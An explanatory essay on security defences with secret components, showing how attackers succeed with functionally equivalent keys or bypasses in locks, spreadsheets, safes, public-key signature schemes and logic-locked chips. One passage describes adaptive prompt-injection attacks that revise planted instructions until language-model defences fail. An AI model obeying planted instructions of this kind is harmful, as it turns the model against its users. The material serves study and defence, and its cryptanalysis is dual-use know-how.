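# Defences with a secret component, and why an attacker needs only something that works like it

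## What it means to protect a system with a secret part

A secret component is the part of a defence that the designer assumes an attacker does not know. An account password is a familiar example. Ciphers have secret keys, and some computer chips do not work properly until their owner loads a private string of bits. Some image classifiers (programs that assign a label to a picture) scramble each picture in a secret way before labelling it. Developers of language-model systems have also used hidden test prompts as secret components.

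Protecting a system with a secret part means preventing what an attacker wants to do, such as open a door, forge a signature or fool a classifier. Designers usually argue that nobody can recover the secret, but an attacker may succeed with another value that works in its place, or without any such value. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) listed finding a "functionally equivalent" signing method as a break separate from finding the key.

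### Secrets and their equivalents

Write F_s for a system F running with a secret s, which the defender draws from a set S of possible secrets. The attacker has a stated goal, such as opening one particular door, and an attack procedure A with a slot in it where the secret would go. Put a value t in the slot, and A(t) either reaches the goal against F_s or fails. The functional equivalents of s are all the values that make the attack succeed:

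E(s) = { t in T : A(t) reaches the goal against F_s }

T is the set of everything the attacker could put in the slot, which may include programs, whole trained models, or numbers too long to be keys. It is often far larger than S, the set of possible keys, so a defender who counts only possible keys can underestimate how much the attacker can search.

An attack on such a system can succeed in four ways. In exact recovery, the attacker finds s itself. The attacker may instead find a functional equivalent, another member of E(s) that works just as well even if it looks nothing like s. The attacker may also find an approximate equivalent, which behaves like s on most inputs, so the attack often works but sometimes fails. In a bypass, the attacker reaches the goal without any t.

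Exact recovery is sometimes impossible even in principle, so it is a poor measure of an attack's success. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attackers who copy a neural network by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. They defined exact extraction as a copy with the same architecture and the same weights, and called that definition "purely a strawman", because many different networks compute the same function. For example, a neuron of the common ReLU type passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. With an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, it turns an input x into 3·max(0, 2x). Multiplying the incoming weight by ten and dividing the outgoing one by ten gives 0.3·max(0, 20x), which equals the original output for every x. Nobody who sees only inputs and outputs can tell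 the two versions apart. An attacker can even add a neuron that never affects the output, which produces a perfect working copy with an architecture the owner never used. In the notation above, that copy belongs to E(s) but lies outside S.

Jagielski and colleagues call a copy functionally equivalent if it gives the same output as the original on every possible input. An attacker with one narrow goal needs less than that, so E(s) as defined here is usually larger than the set of functionally equivalent copies. Jagielski and colleagues also define fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original assign the same label to an input drawn from some chosen distribution. Fidelity is the natural measure of an approximate equivalent.

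Copying a network exactly can take far more queries than copying it approximately. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, whose output differs from zero on at most a fraction 1/p^k of all inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so with k = 4 the network responds to at most about one input in 4.3 billion. Finding those inputs takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case. A copy that always returns zero takes no queries to build and agrees with the original on all other inputs, so it is close to perfect for almost any purpose except finding the rare ones.

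### A lock that checks a remainder

Suppose a door lock takes a four-digit code, and the owner picks 4821 from the 10,000 possibilities. To save memory, the manufacturer made the lock store only the remainder when the code is divided by 97, which here is 68, and open for any entry with the same remainder. So 103 codes open the door, starting with 0068, 0165 and 0262 and continuing in steps of 97 up to 9962. A blind guess succeeds about once in 97 tries, not once in 10,000 as the owner expects. An attacker who enters 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on is certain to get in by 0096, and will need 49 tries on average.

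The attacker never learns the owner's code. After the door opens, 103 codes could still be the owner's, and further experiments with the lock can't narrow them down because all 103 open it. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that nobody can extract the code from the lock. If the keypad accepts longer entries, 10059 also opens the door, although no owner could have chosen it.

The set of equivalents depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the code because the owner also uses it for a bank card gains little from 0068. For that attacker, the only member of E(s) is 4821, and the lock's crude check happens to protect it.

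*16-bit Hash Collisions in .xls Spreadsheets* (Stevens, 2024) describes the sheet protection in the older Excel file format, which reduces any password to one of only 32,768 check values. Six lowercase letters allow about 309 million passwords, an average of more than 9,000 for each check value. Stevens protected a sheet with the password "azeqsdwxc", which was not in his cracking tool's word list. The tool then looked up the sheet's check value in a table with one password for each possible value. It returned "bbbbhz", which has the same check value and opened the sheet. Because the table covers every check value, the tool can open any sheet protected this way, however carefully the owner chose the password.

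### What decides whether a secret protects

Whether a secret protects a system depends on how common its equivalents are, how much feedback guides the search for one, and whether an attacker can bypass the secret. Mechanical safes illustrate all three well because the safe trade has long measured them. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) collects the figures.

If an attacker draws guesses at random, and each has probability q of landing in E(s), the expected number of guesses is 1/q, whatever the size of S. When only the exact key works and the key is 128 random bits long, 1/q is about 3.4 × 10^38 and guessing is hopeless. A safe with a 100-mark dial and a three-number combination has far fewer distinct combinations than the advertised million, because the mechanism tolerates small errors. On some models the tolerance is up to 1.25 marks either way, which leaves as few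 as 40 distinct positions per number and 64,000 distinct combinations. Limits on the last number cut that to 51,200. Some manufacturers also advise customers to avoid combinations that do not look random, and Blaze calculated that following this advice on the loosest dials leaves only 22,330, less than 2.5 percent of the advertised million.

Even 51,200 combinations are too many for a burglar to try by hand. Feedback, meaning anything that lets the attacker see that one guess is closer to working than another, can reduce the number of tries needed. If the remainder lock showed after each failed entry whether its remainder was too high or too low, seven tries would always be enough, because each one halves the possibilities. Safe dials give subtler hints. Small imperfections in the mechanism let a skilled person infer its internal state from the outside, which the trade calls manipulation.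 Locks in the best American class must withstand an expert for at least twenty hours. According to Blaze, the vast majority of commercial safes have locks from a lower class with only "moderate" resistance, or no rating at all.

An attacker can also get feedback through a channel that the designer never thought of as an output. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a functionally equivalent neural network by measuring the power a microprocessor drew while running it. Their own result, about networks that take p^k queries to copy, assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, so it gives no assurance against an attacker who can also measure power.

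A burglar can bypass the combination by drilling. The best commercial ratings that Blaze lists are for only 15, 30 or 60 minutes of resistance to forced entry. These are laboratory times under conditions that favour the attacker, and a real break-in usually takes longer. A motorised dialler, by contrast, needs a night or a weekend to try the combinations of most three-number locks. So the number of combinations hardly matters to a burglar who does not mind leaving traces. The spreadsheet password does not encrypt anything, so Stevens could likewise remove the protection from the file without any password. He recommends a colliding password only to people who cannot or do not want to alter the file.

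A strong answer to one of these questions does not make up for a weak answer to another. If an attacker can bypass the secret, it is worthless even when it has only one equivalent and the attacker gets no feedback. A system that can't be bypassed can still be broken if one guess in 97 works.

### What to assume about the attacker

The oldest rule on the subject comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six requirements for a military telegraph cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble" (translated by Petitcolas, 2023, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Kerckhoffs explained that he meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and devices, not of the key. So many people handle these materials that any engagement might expose them. He wanted the army to adopt only a method that it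 could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas concludes more generally from Kerckhoffs's list that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Security researchers largely agree that hiding a design does more harm than good, though the idea of safety through hiding still appeals to people outside the field. Park and Park (2026) support the researchers' view with game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

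Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if there is an efficient way to generate a new secret when the old one leaks, and if an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about the secret. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They accept fresh randomness for every input, provided that the attacker knows its distribution.

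These rules are necessary but not sufficient. The remainder lock fully satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since its maker could publish the whole design and keep only the code private, and its owner can change the code in seconds. It fails the ban on extracting "any information", because a successful entry reveals the remainder, but a designer who reads that condition as "nobody can find the code" would pass it. Neither condition addresses an attack with the drill.

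A threat model states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning along much the same lines. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. When a defence has a secret component, the attacker's goal is the part of the threat model that needs the closest reading. A designer who writes "the attacker wants to learn the key" has excluded, before testing begins, any attacker who finds something that works like the key or gets around the defence without it.

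Access is white-box when the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and black-box when the attacker knows nothing about its internals and can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) places grey-box access between the two and adds a no-box case, where the attacker cannot even query the system. As Carlini and colleagues use the term "white-box", the attacker may still lack a key. A system that survives white-box attack will also survive black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

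However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) observes that earlier work used these labels to mean different things. It instead lists what a defender might share or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness used at test time, and query access. It holds that a convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the system.

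A working copy that an attacker can query but not open is an oracle. The attacker can send it inputs, record the outputs, and use them to train a surrogate, a model built to stand in for the hidden one. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, which turns a black-box problem into a white-box one. Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the more closely the surrogate matches the original, the more of the adversarial examples made on it will also fool the original.

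An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use, since existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of language-model defences, adds that a fair test should not artificially limit the attacker's computing budget, and reports breaking 12 well-known defences fully or substantially under those terms. The attacker may not need to see inside the system. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. Several defences held up well against fixed, ready-made injections, but success rates against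 them reached up to 50 percent when an attacker with only black-box access could watch the outcome of each attempt and revise the planted text.

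## 1978 to 2022: public-key schemes broken without the original key

In public-key cryptography, each user has two related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key should be able to read it. For digital signatures, the owner signs with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker with unlimited time could always work out a private key that fits the public one, so designers rely on that calculation being too slow. Several schemes failed because attackers found a faster calculation, which either produced a different private key that also worked or made a private key unnecessary.

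### The knapsack scheme

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the earliest public-key schemes in 1978. They based it on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. A list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. But the problem is easy when each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it, as in 2, 3, 6, 13, 27, 52. To find which of these add up to 9, you can work down from the largest. The numbers 52, 27 and 13 are too big, 6 fits and leaves 3, and 3 fits and leaves nothing.

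The owner of a key disguises an easy sequence like this one by choosing a modulus larger than the sum of the sequence, here 105 against a sum of 103, and a multiplier that shares no factor with the modulus, here 31. Multiplying each number by 31 and keeping the remainder after division by 105 gives the public key 62, 93, 81, 88, 102, 37, which no longer looks easy. A sender encrypts six bits by adding the public numbers in the positions where the message has a 1, so 011000 becomes 93 + 81 = 174.

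To decrypt, the owner multiplies by 61, which undoes multiplying by 31 because 31 × 61 = 1,891 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. Multiplying the ciphertext, 174, by 61 gives 10,614, which leaves a remainder of 9. In the secret sequence, 9 is 3 + 6, so the message has 1s in the second and third positions.

*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (Shamir, 1983) describes an attack that Shamir first presented in 1982. The attack looks for any multiplier and modulus that turn the public numbers into an easy sequence, whether or not they are the owner's. The university course notes *4.5.3 Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* call these two numbers a "trapdoor pair". In the example, an eavesdropper can multiply each public number by 79 and keep the remainder after division by 136. The results are 2, 3, 7, 16, 34 and 67, and again each number exceeds the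 sum of those before it. Multiplying the ciphertext, 174, by 79 gives 13,746, which leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 136. Since 10 is the sum of the second and third numbers in the new sequence, 3 and 7, the eavesdropper reads 011000 as well.

This works for every message. Multiplying a ciphertext by 79 multiplies each public number in it by 79, so the remainder after dividing by 136 equals the sum of the corresponding numbers in the new sequence. All six of those numbers add up to 129, so no sum can reach the modulus of 136. The eavesdropper never learns the owner's multiplier, modulus or sequence, and doesn't need them.

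Multiplying the public numbers by the owner's ratio, 61/105, gives about 36.02, 54.03, 47.06, 51.12, 59.26 and 21.50. The parts after the decimal point are the owner's secret numbers divided by 105, so they also form an easy sequence, and they add up to less than 1. Any ratio that produces decimal parts with these two properties will decrypt. The first few decimal parts must be very small, so the ratio must lie just above a fraction with denominator 62 and just above one with denominator 93. Few places between 0 and 1 meet several such conditions at once. Here 36/62 and 54/93 both equal 18/31, or about 0.58065, and every ratio between that value and 226/389, or about 0.58098, works. This range contains the ratios of both trapdoor pairs, 61/105 and 79/136, as well as 97/167. Adding 18 to the multiplier and 31 to the modulus always produces another working pair, so the owner's key has infinitely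 many equivalents.

A ratio picked at random between 0 and 1 lands in this range about once in 3,000 tries. With keys of realistic size, random guessing would be hopeless. Shamir's attack succeeds because it uses the public numbers to work out where to look. It does this with an algorithm for solving inequalities in whole numbers, which is fast as long as there are only a few unknowns.

Shamir's attack fails on some keys. In *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Lagarias proved that one variant of the attack breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of keys, where n is the number of public numbers and c depends on how much longer the ciphertext is than the message. That fraction approaches 1 as n grows, so using longer keys does not prevent the attack.

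Shamir had earlier found a reason to trust the scheme. His paper *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoors is as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. His later attack breaks the basic scheme without solving knapsack problems in general, because it only has to work on the lists that users publish, all of which are made by disguising an easy sequence.

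### Four ways to break a signature scheme

Cryptographers needed a vocabulary for attacks like this one, in which the key stays secret and the scheme is still worthless. Before 1988 they often called a signature scheme "secure" without saying against what. Goldwasser and colleagues set out four kinds of break, from the most severe to the least:

- In a total break, the attacker computes the owner's secret key.
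- In universal forgery, the attacker finds an efficient signing algorithm that is "functionally equivalent" to the owner's, possibly based on different secret information.
- In selective forgery, the attacker forges a signature on one particular message chosen in advance.
- In existential forgery, the attacker forges a signature on at least one message but has no control over which, so the message may be nonsense.

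A total break means recovering the exact key, and universal forgery means finding a functional equivalent. The two weaker breaks, selective and existential forgery, can be bypasses, since an attacker may achieve them without anything like a key. Merkle and Hellman proposed their knapsack scheme for signing as well as encryption, and Goldwasser and colleagues classed Shamir's attack on it as universal forgery.

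RSA, still the best-known signature scheme, allows some of the weaker breaks without the secret key. In a toy version with modulus 55, a number s is a valid signature on a message m if s³ leaves the remainder m when divided by 55. An attacker can pick s = 4 and compute 4³ = 64, which leaves 9. The attacker now has a valid signature on the message 9, which is an existential forgery. Selective forgery takes some help from the owner. If the owner signs 2 and 3, the signatures are 18 and 42. An attacker can multiply them to get 756, which leaves 41, the valid signature on 6. The usual remedy, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is to accept only messages with a special format, such as a long checksum, which a number produced in this way is unlikely to have.

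John Pollard broke the signature scheme of Ong, Schnorr and Shamir without recovering its secret key. In this scheme, a signature on a message m is a pair of numbers x and y for which x² + ky² leaves the remainder m when divided by n, where k and n are public. The owner knows a secret u whose square equals −k modulo n, so x² + ky² can be written as (x + uy)(x − uy) modulo n, which makes the equation easy to solve. Recovering u was provably as hard as factoring n, even for an attacker who could ask for signatures on chosen messages. Pollard found a way to solve the equation directly for any message, using only the public key. The proof was still correct, because it covered only attacks that recover the secret.

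Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved that, for their own scheme, "forgery, and not merely obtaining the secret key", is hard. This includes existential forgery, which means producing even one forged signature. An attacker with the key, an equivalent key, or a trick that needs no key could do that, so the proof covers all of these attacks, including tricks nobody has thought of yet.

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave the attacker as much help as they could. They allowed an adaptive chosen-message attack, in which the attacker asks the owner to sign messages and can choose each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. They justified this with the example of a notary, who has to sign almost any document a client brings.

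An attacker who can request signatures on chosen numbers can recover the secret key in Michael Rabin's signature scheme. A signature on m is a square root of m modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. An attacker who only sees signatures on messages that others picked can't forge a signature on a given message without being able to factor n. But suppose n is 77, and the attacker squares 10 to get 100 and asks for a signature on the remainder, 23. This number has four square roots modulo 77 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the key's owner can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the owner returns 45, the attacker adds 10 and finds that 55 and 77 share the factor 11. The root 32 also reveals the factors, so each request has a probability of one half of producing a total break.

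Many cryptographers thought that no signature scheme could be both provably as hard to forge as factoring and secure against an attacker who can request signatures. A proof that forgery is as hard as factoring normally shows how to factor the public modulus n using any forger. An attacker who can request signatures could then use the owner in place of the forger and factor n by following the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided this problem with randomness. Their signer has two public moduli and signs in two steps, first authenticating a random value and then using that value to authenticate the message. A forger could still be used to factor one of the two moduli, but the real owner's signatures could not.

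Under the resulting standard, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, the attacker receives the public key and obtains signatures on any messages, one after another. The attacker succeeds by producing a valid signature on some message that the owner never signed. A scheme meets the standard if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of success. The specification of a later signature scheme, *TUOV*, gives this as the standard definition of security for signatures, and researchers have since built backdoors for machine-learning models out of schemes that meet it. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues still depends on the assumption that factoring (or a somewhat more general problem) is hard. They also limited the attacker to using the scheme in a "natural manner", so the proof does not cover someone who measures the signer's power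 consumption.

### Oil, vinegar and equivalent keys

A large enough quantum computer would factor numbers quickly and so break RSA. Researchers have therefore looked for signature schemes based on other problems, such as solving many quadratic equations at once. In these schemes, the public key P is a list of quadratic polynomials in many variables, which take values in a finite field, a small number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A signature on a message m is any x for which P(x) = m, so checking one is easy, but finding one is hard in general.

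Jacques Patarin gave the signer a shortcut by dividing the variables into two kinds, "oil" and "vinegar". The signer has a secret list of polynomials F in which no two oil variables are multiplied together. Once the signer picks random values for the vinegar variables, the equations are linear in the oil variables, and the signer can solve them with school algebra. To hide this structure, the signer mixes all the variables with a secret invertible linear map T and publishes only the combination P = F∘T, which means "apply T, then F". To sign m, the signer solves F(y) = m and undoes the mixing to get x = T⁻¹(y).

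Many other pairs of secrets produce exactly the same public key. Take any invertible linear map Σ that sends the oil space to itself, the oil space being the set of points where all vinegar variables are zero. Then

P = F∘T = (F∘Σ)∘(Σ⁻¹∘T)

because Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel. The pair (F∘Σ, Σ⁻¹∘T) is a working private key, since F∘Σ still has no products of two oil variables. For example, let F be ov + v², with one oil variable o and one vinegar variable v, and let Σ replace o by 2o + 3v and leave v alone. The new polynomial is (2o + 3v)v + v² = 2ov + 4v², which contains no o² and is just as easy to solve. A map that swapped o and v would turn F into ov + o² and ruin the shortcut.

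An attacker therefore doesn't need T. Any map that moves the oil space back into place will work, so the attacker only has to find that space's location among the public variables. In 1998, Kipnis and Shamir's *Cryptanalysis of the Oil and Vinegar Signature Scheme* found the space "in a matter of seconds" for all reasonable key sizes of the original scheme, which had equal numbers of oil and vinegar variables.

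In the Oil and Vinegar signature scheme, the quadratic part of each secret polynomial can be written as a square matrix. Since no two oil variables are multiplied together, the top left quarter of each matrix contains only zeros. Each matrix therefore maps the oil space into the vinegar space, where all oil variables are zero. When the two spaces are the same size, the inverse of another such matrix maps the vinegar space back to the oil space, so the product of the two maps the oil space to itself. The attacker can compute the corresponding products from the public matrices, and each one maps the hidden oil space to itself. Random matrices almost never share such a subspace, so the attacker can recognise the hidden one.

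Kipnis and Shamir gave two methods for extracting the oil space. One uses the characteristic polynomial, which anyone can calculate from a matrix. For these products, it always splits into two factors of equal degree. If the two factors are different and neither splits further, the attacker can compute the oil space from one of them with standard linear algebra. The attacker tries random combinations of the products until the factors meet these conditions, then picks any coordinates that separate the oil space from the rest and signs with the owner's algorithm. Kipnis and Shamir noted that the forger can sign any message but "cannot reconstruct an identical secret key".

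They also dealt with a way of disguising the matrices. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, a designer can replace the telltale quarter of zeros with other values without changing what the polynomials compute. Don Coppersmith pointed out that adding each matrix to its mirror image cancels these values and restores the zeros.

### More vinegar than oil

Kipnis, Patarin and Goubin (1999), in *Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar Signature Schemes*, repaired the scheme by adding vinegar variables. With m oil variables and a larger number v of vinegar variables, the vinegar space is too big for the trick with the inverse matrices. The second matrix still returns the vinegar space to a space that contains the oil space, but a vector that started in the oil space need not come back to it. The attacker has to try combinations until one happens to work, which takes an expected q^(v−m−1) × m⁴ steps or so over a field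 of q elements. Having only one more vinegar variable than oil variables hardly helps, since the first factor is then 1. With 44 oil and 68 vinegar variables over a field of 256 elements, the attack takes about 2^206 steps.

The repair did not reduce the number of equivalent keys. Kipnis and colleagues even argued that, once v reaches about m²/2, almost any random list of m quadratic polynomials has an oil-and-vinegar form in suitable coordinates, even if it was not built with one. Finding those coordinates means solving about m³/2 equations in m(m + v) unknowns. When v is that large, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, so a solution is expected. Kipnis and colleagues added that the solution might still be hard to find, and that this is why the scheme might be secure.

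Adding more vinegar variables eventually makes the problem easy again. When v is at least m², the equations leave enough freedom for an attacker to construct suitable coordinates one at a time by solving only linear equations. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, the attacker can then generally find a signature quickly. The private key therefore has equivalents at every setting, and the difficulty of finding one rises and then falls as the signer adds vinegar variables.

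### Rainbow's weekend on a laptop

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, stacks oil-and-vinegar systems in layers for efficiency. By 2022 it was one of three signature finalists in NIST's process for choosing standards meant to resist quantum computers. Beullens then recovered a private key for the smallest parameters of Rainbow's second-round version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop (*Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*).

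Beullens describes the private key as a set of hidden subspaces instead of a particular pair of maps. Pairs that differ only by a change of coordinates then count as the same key, so what he calls "key recovery" includes finding an equivalent key. One of the subspaces, O₂, has 32 dimensions, and every public polynomial is zero on it.

The attack begins with a random point x. The expression P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y) is linear in y and maps O₂ into another space with 32 dimensions. About once in 15 tries, this map sends some nonzero vector of O₂ to zero. This gives the attacker linear equations for that vector in addition to the quadratic ones, which eliminate most of the unknowns. The remaining system has 63 equations in 31 unknowns, and the laptop solved it in 3 hours and 32 minutes. Fifteen such attempts take about 53 hours. Beullens also tested 4,000 random points and found 242 that gave such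 a vector, close to the predicted 266.

A single vector from O₂ is enough to remove Rainbow's outer layer. This leaves a small oil-and-vinegar system with 32 equations in 64 variables. It has as many oil variables as vinegar variables, so the attack by Kipnis and Shamir breaks it. The final version of Rainbow had larger parameters, and Beullens estimated that breaking the smallest parameter set would take about 256 times as long, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop and much less with more computers.

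At Rainbow's higher security levels, the inner system has more vinegar variables than oil variables and resists known key-recovery methods. But it is small enough that an attacker who has removed the outer layer can solve its equations directly for each message, with less work than removing that layer took. The attacker can therefore forge signatures with only part of the private key. Beullens reduced the work at both levels by a factor of about a million, to about 2^157 and 2^206 basic operations for the final parameters, which is still far more than anyone can carry out.

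### Where unbalanced oil and vinegar stands

Beullens concluded that there was little reason to prefer Rainbow to plain unbalanced oil and vinegar, which is older and simpler and which his attacks did not seem to affect. Within months Yang (2022), in *UOV parameters*, proposed specific parameters for the older scheme. One set uses 44 oil and 68 vinegar variables over a field of 256 elements. At that size there are about 10^23,000 possible choices of Σ, and each gives another valid private key for the signer's public key. Even so, a random T is one of these keys only about once in 10^7,200 tries. Having so many equivalent keys is harmless as long as nobody has a way to find one, whereas a burglar could find one of the remainder lock's 103 working codes in an afternoon.

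How hard it is to find a key that works like the original depends on the known attacks, which have improved. NIST is running a separate process for additional signature schemes, and its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) includes unbalanced oil and vinegar. The third round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). When NIST updated its list in October 2026, the scheme was still a candidate and had not been standardised or broken.

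Its safety margin has shrunk, however. Ran (2025), in *Wedges, oil, and vinegar*, found a new key-recovery attack that uses an extra regularity in the public key in fields where 1 + 1 = 0. Most schemes of this family use such fields for speed. Furue and Ikematsu (2026), in *Key Recovery Attacks on UOV Using p^ℓ-truncated Polynomial Rings*, developed the approach further. Wiggers, in *History*, a log of attacks on the candidates, lists the work needed to break the four second-round parameter sets as about 2^128, 2^159, 2^182 and 2^223 operations. He marks all four with a warning but none as broken. The lowest figure, for the set with 44 oil and 68 vinegar variables, is right at his threshold of 2^128.

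Ran's attack works only when there are fewer than twice as many vinegar variables as oil variables. In August 2026, Ikematsu and Furue removed that limit in *Extending the Applicability of Algebraic Key Recovery Attacks*. Their method also applies to SNOVA, a relative of unbalanced oil and vinegar with smaller public keys, and lowers the estimated number of operations needed to break one SNOVA parameter set to 2^103.

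SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that an AI model also found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based candidate, and used it to recover keys from a reduced-size version in under four hours. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. In December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

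## 2008 to 2026: locked chips and keys that merely work

Chip designers also rely on secret keys, but their attackers can often buy a working copy of the protected system. Many companies that design chips send the full layout to an outside factory, which could make extra chips to sell or copy the design. Logic locking defends against both. The designer adds logic gates with extra inputs for a secret key, and the chip computes the right outputs only when the key is correct. The factory builds the chips without knowing the key, and the designer later loads it into tamper-proof memory on each chip that goes on sale. Older papers call the technique "logic encryption", although it does not encrypt anything. Roy and colleagues proposed an early scheme, EPIC, in 2008 (Pearce, 2026, *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*).

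*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) describes an attacker who has the locked netlist, a complete list of the chip's gates and wires, and a working chip from the open market. The working chip contains the correct key, so the attacker can use it as an oracle.

An attacker can break a careless lock even without a working chip. Guin and Subramanyan (2019), in *Logic Locking*, give the example of a designer who cuts a wire and inserts an AND gate with a key bit as its second input. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a key bit of 0 would hold the output at 0 permanently. Anyone who sees the gate therefore knows that the key bit must be 1. To avoid this, designers often use XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. A key bit of 1 then inverts the signal and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged, and either could be correct.

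### The distinguishing-input attack

An attacker could feed random inputs to the working chip and look for a key that reproduces all the answers. But two keys may agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next one, so the attacker doesn't know when to stop. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, solved this problem with a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. Their attack has four steps:

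1. Describe two copies of the locked circuit that share the same inputs but may have different keys. Ask the solver for an input and two keys that make the copies' outputs differ.
2. Apply that input to the working chip and record the output.
3. From now on, consider only keys that give this output for this input. This rules out at least one of the two keys, and often a great many others.
4. Repeat until the solver proves that no remaining keys disagree on any input.

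The designer's own key is consistent with every answer from the working chip, so the attacker never rules it out. Once all the remaining keys make the locked chip give the same output for every input, that output must match the working chip's, and the attacker can use any of those keys.

For example, a circuit might have two ordinary inputs, a and b, and two key bits, k1 and k2. Its output is (a AND b) XOR k1 XOR k2, and the designer chose the key 00. The solver might propose the input a = 1, b = 1, on which key 00 gives 1 and key 01 gives 0. The working chip outputs 1, which rules out 01 and 10 and leaves 00 and 11. The solver finds no input that separates these two, because key 11 inverts the signal twice, which restores it, so the attack ends after one query. The attacker may well load 11 into a pirated chip, which will work perfectly, and will never learn which of the two keys the designer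 chose.

Larger locks have many more equivalent keys. Thornton's *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) counted exactly how many keys remained possible after each query to an eight-bit adder with a 24-bit lock. When the key gates were placed at random, the count fell to 8,192 and stayed there because those keys all give the same output for every input, which means 13 of the 24 key bits added no protection.

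Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published locking schemes and found all of them vulnerable, unlocking 418 of 441 circuits (95 percent). A 2012 attack had broken an earlier scheme by isolating one key bit at a time, and researchers had responded by placing key gates so that they interfered with each other. This does little against an attacker who considers whole keys at once. When Thornton locked the same adder this way, eight random queries cut the 16.8 million possible keys to one. He also found a published circuit, a multiplier with a 64-bit key, for which 23 random queries left only the correct key.

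### Wrong keys that are almost right

The circuit that best resisted the 2015 attack, c2670, was small. Guin and Subramanyan attribute its resistance to a tree of AND gates that compares input bits with key bits. The tree's output changes only when every bit matches, so a typical query rules out just one key.

Designers then began adding such comparisons on purpose, in designs called point-function locks, such as the early examples SARLock and Anti-SAT. In SARLock, a wrong key makes the chip err only on the input that matches that key. With 16 key bits, the attacker needs a separate query to rule out each of the 65,535 wrong keys, and each additional bit roughly doubles the number of queries. Thornton built a 24-bit lock of this type and found that 300 queries removed exactly 300 keys, leaving 16,776,916.

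Anti-SAT has many equivalent keys. In the basic version, the key has two halves, and the added block does nothing whenever they match. If each half has 16 bits, 65,536 keys work. An attacker who recognises an undisguised block can set all its key bits to zero.

Even without an exactly equivalent key, an attacker can get very close to the correct behaviour. A wrong 16-bit SARLock key fails on only one of 65,536 combinations of the compared inputs, and wrong keys fail even less often when the key is longer. A chip that processes a billion random inputs per second would make about 15,000 errors per second with a wrong 16-bit key, but only about one every 585 years with a wrong 64-bit key.

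In *Appsat*, Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017) designed an attack to find such approximate keys. It begins like the 2015 attack but pauses at intervals to test its current candidate key against the working chip on random inputs. If the error rate stays below a chosen limit for several rounds, the attack stops and returns that key. Otherwise, it adds the inputs that produced errors to its list of constraints and continues.

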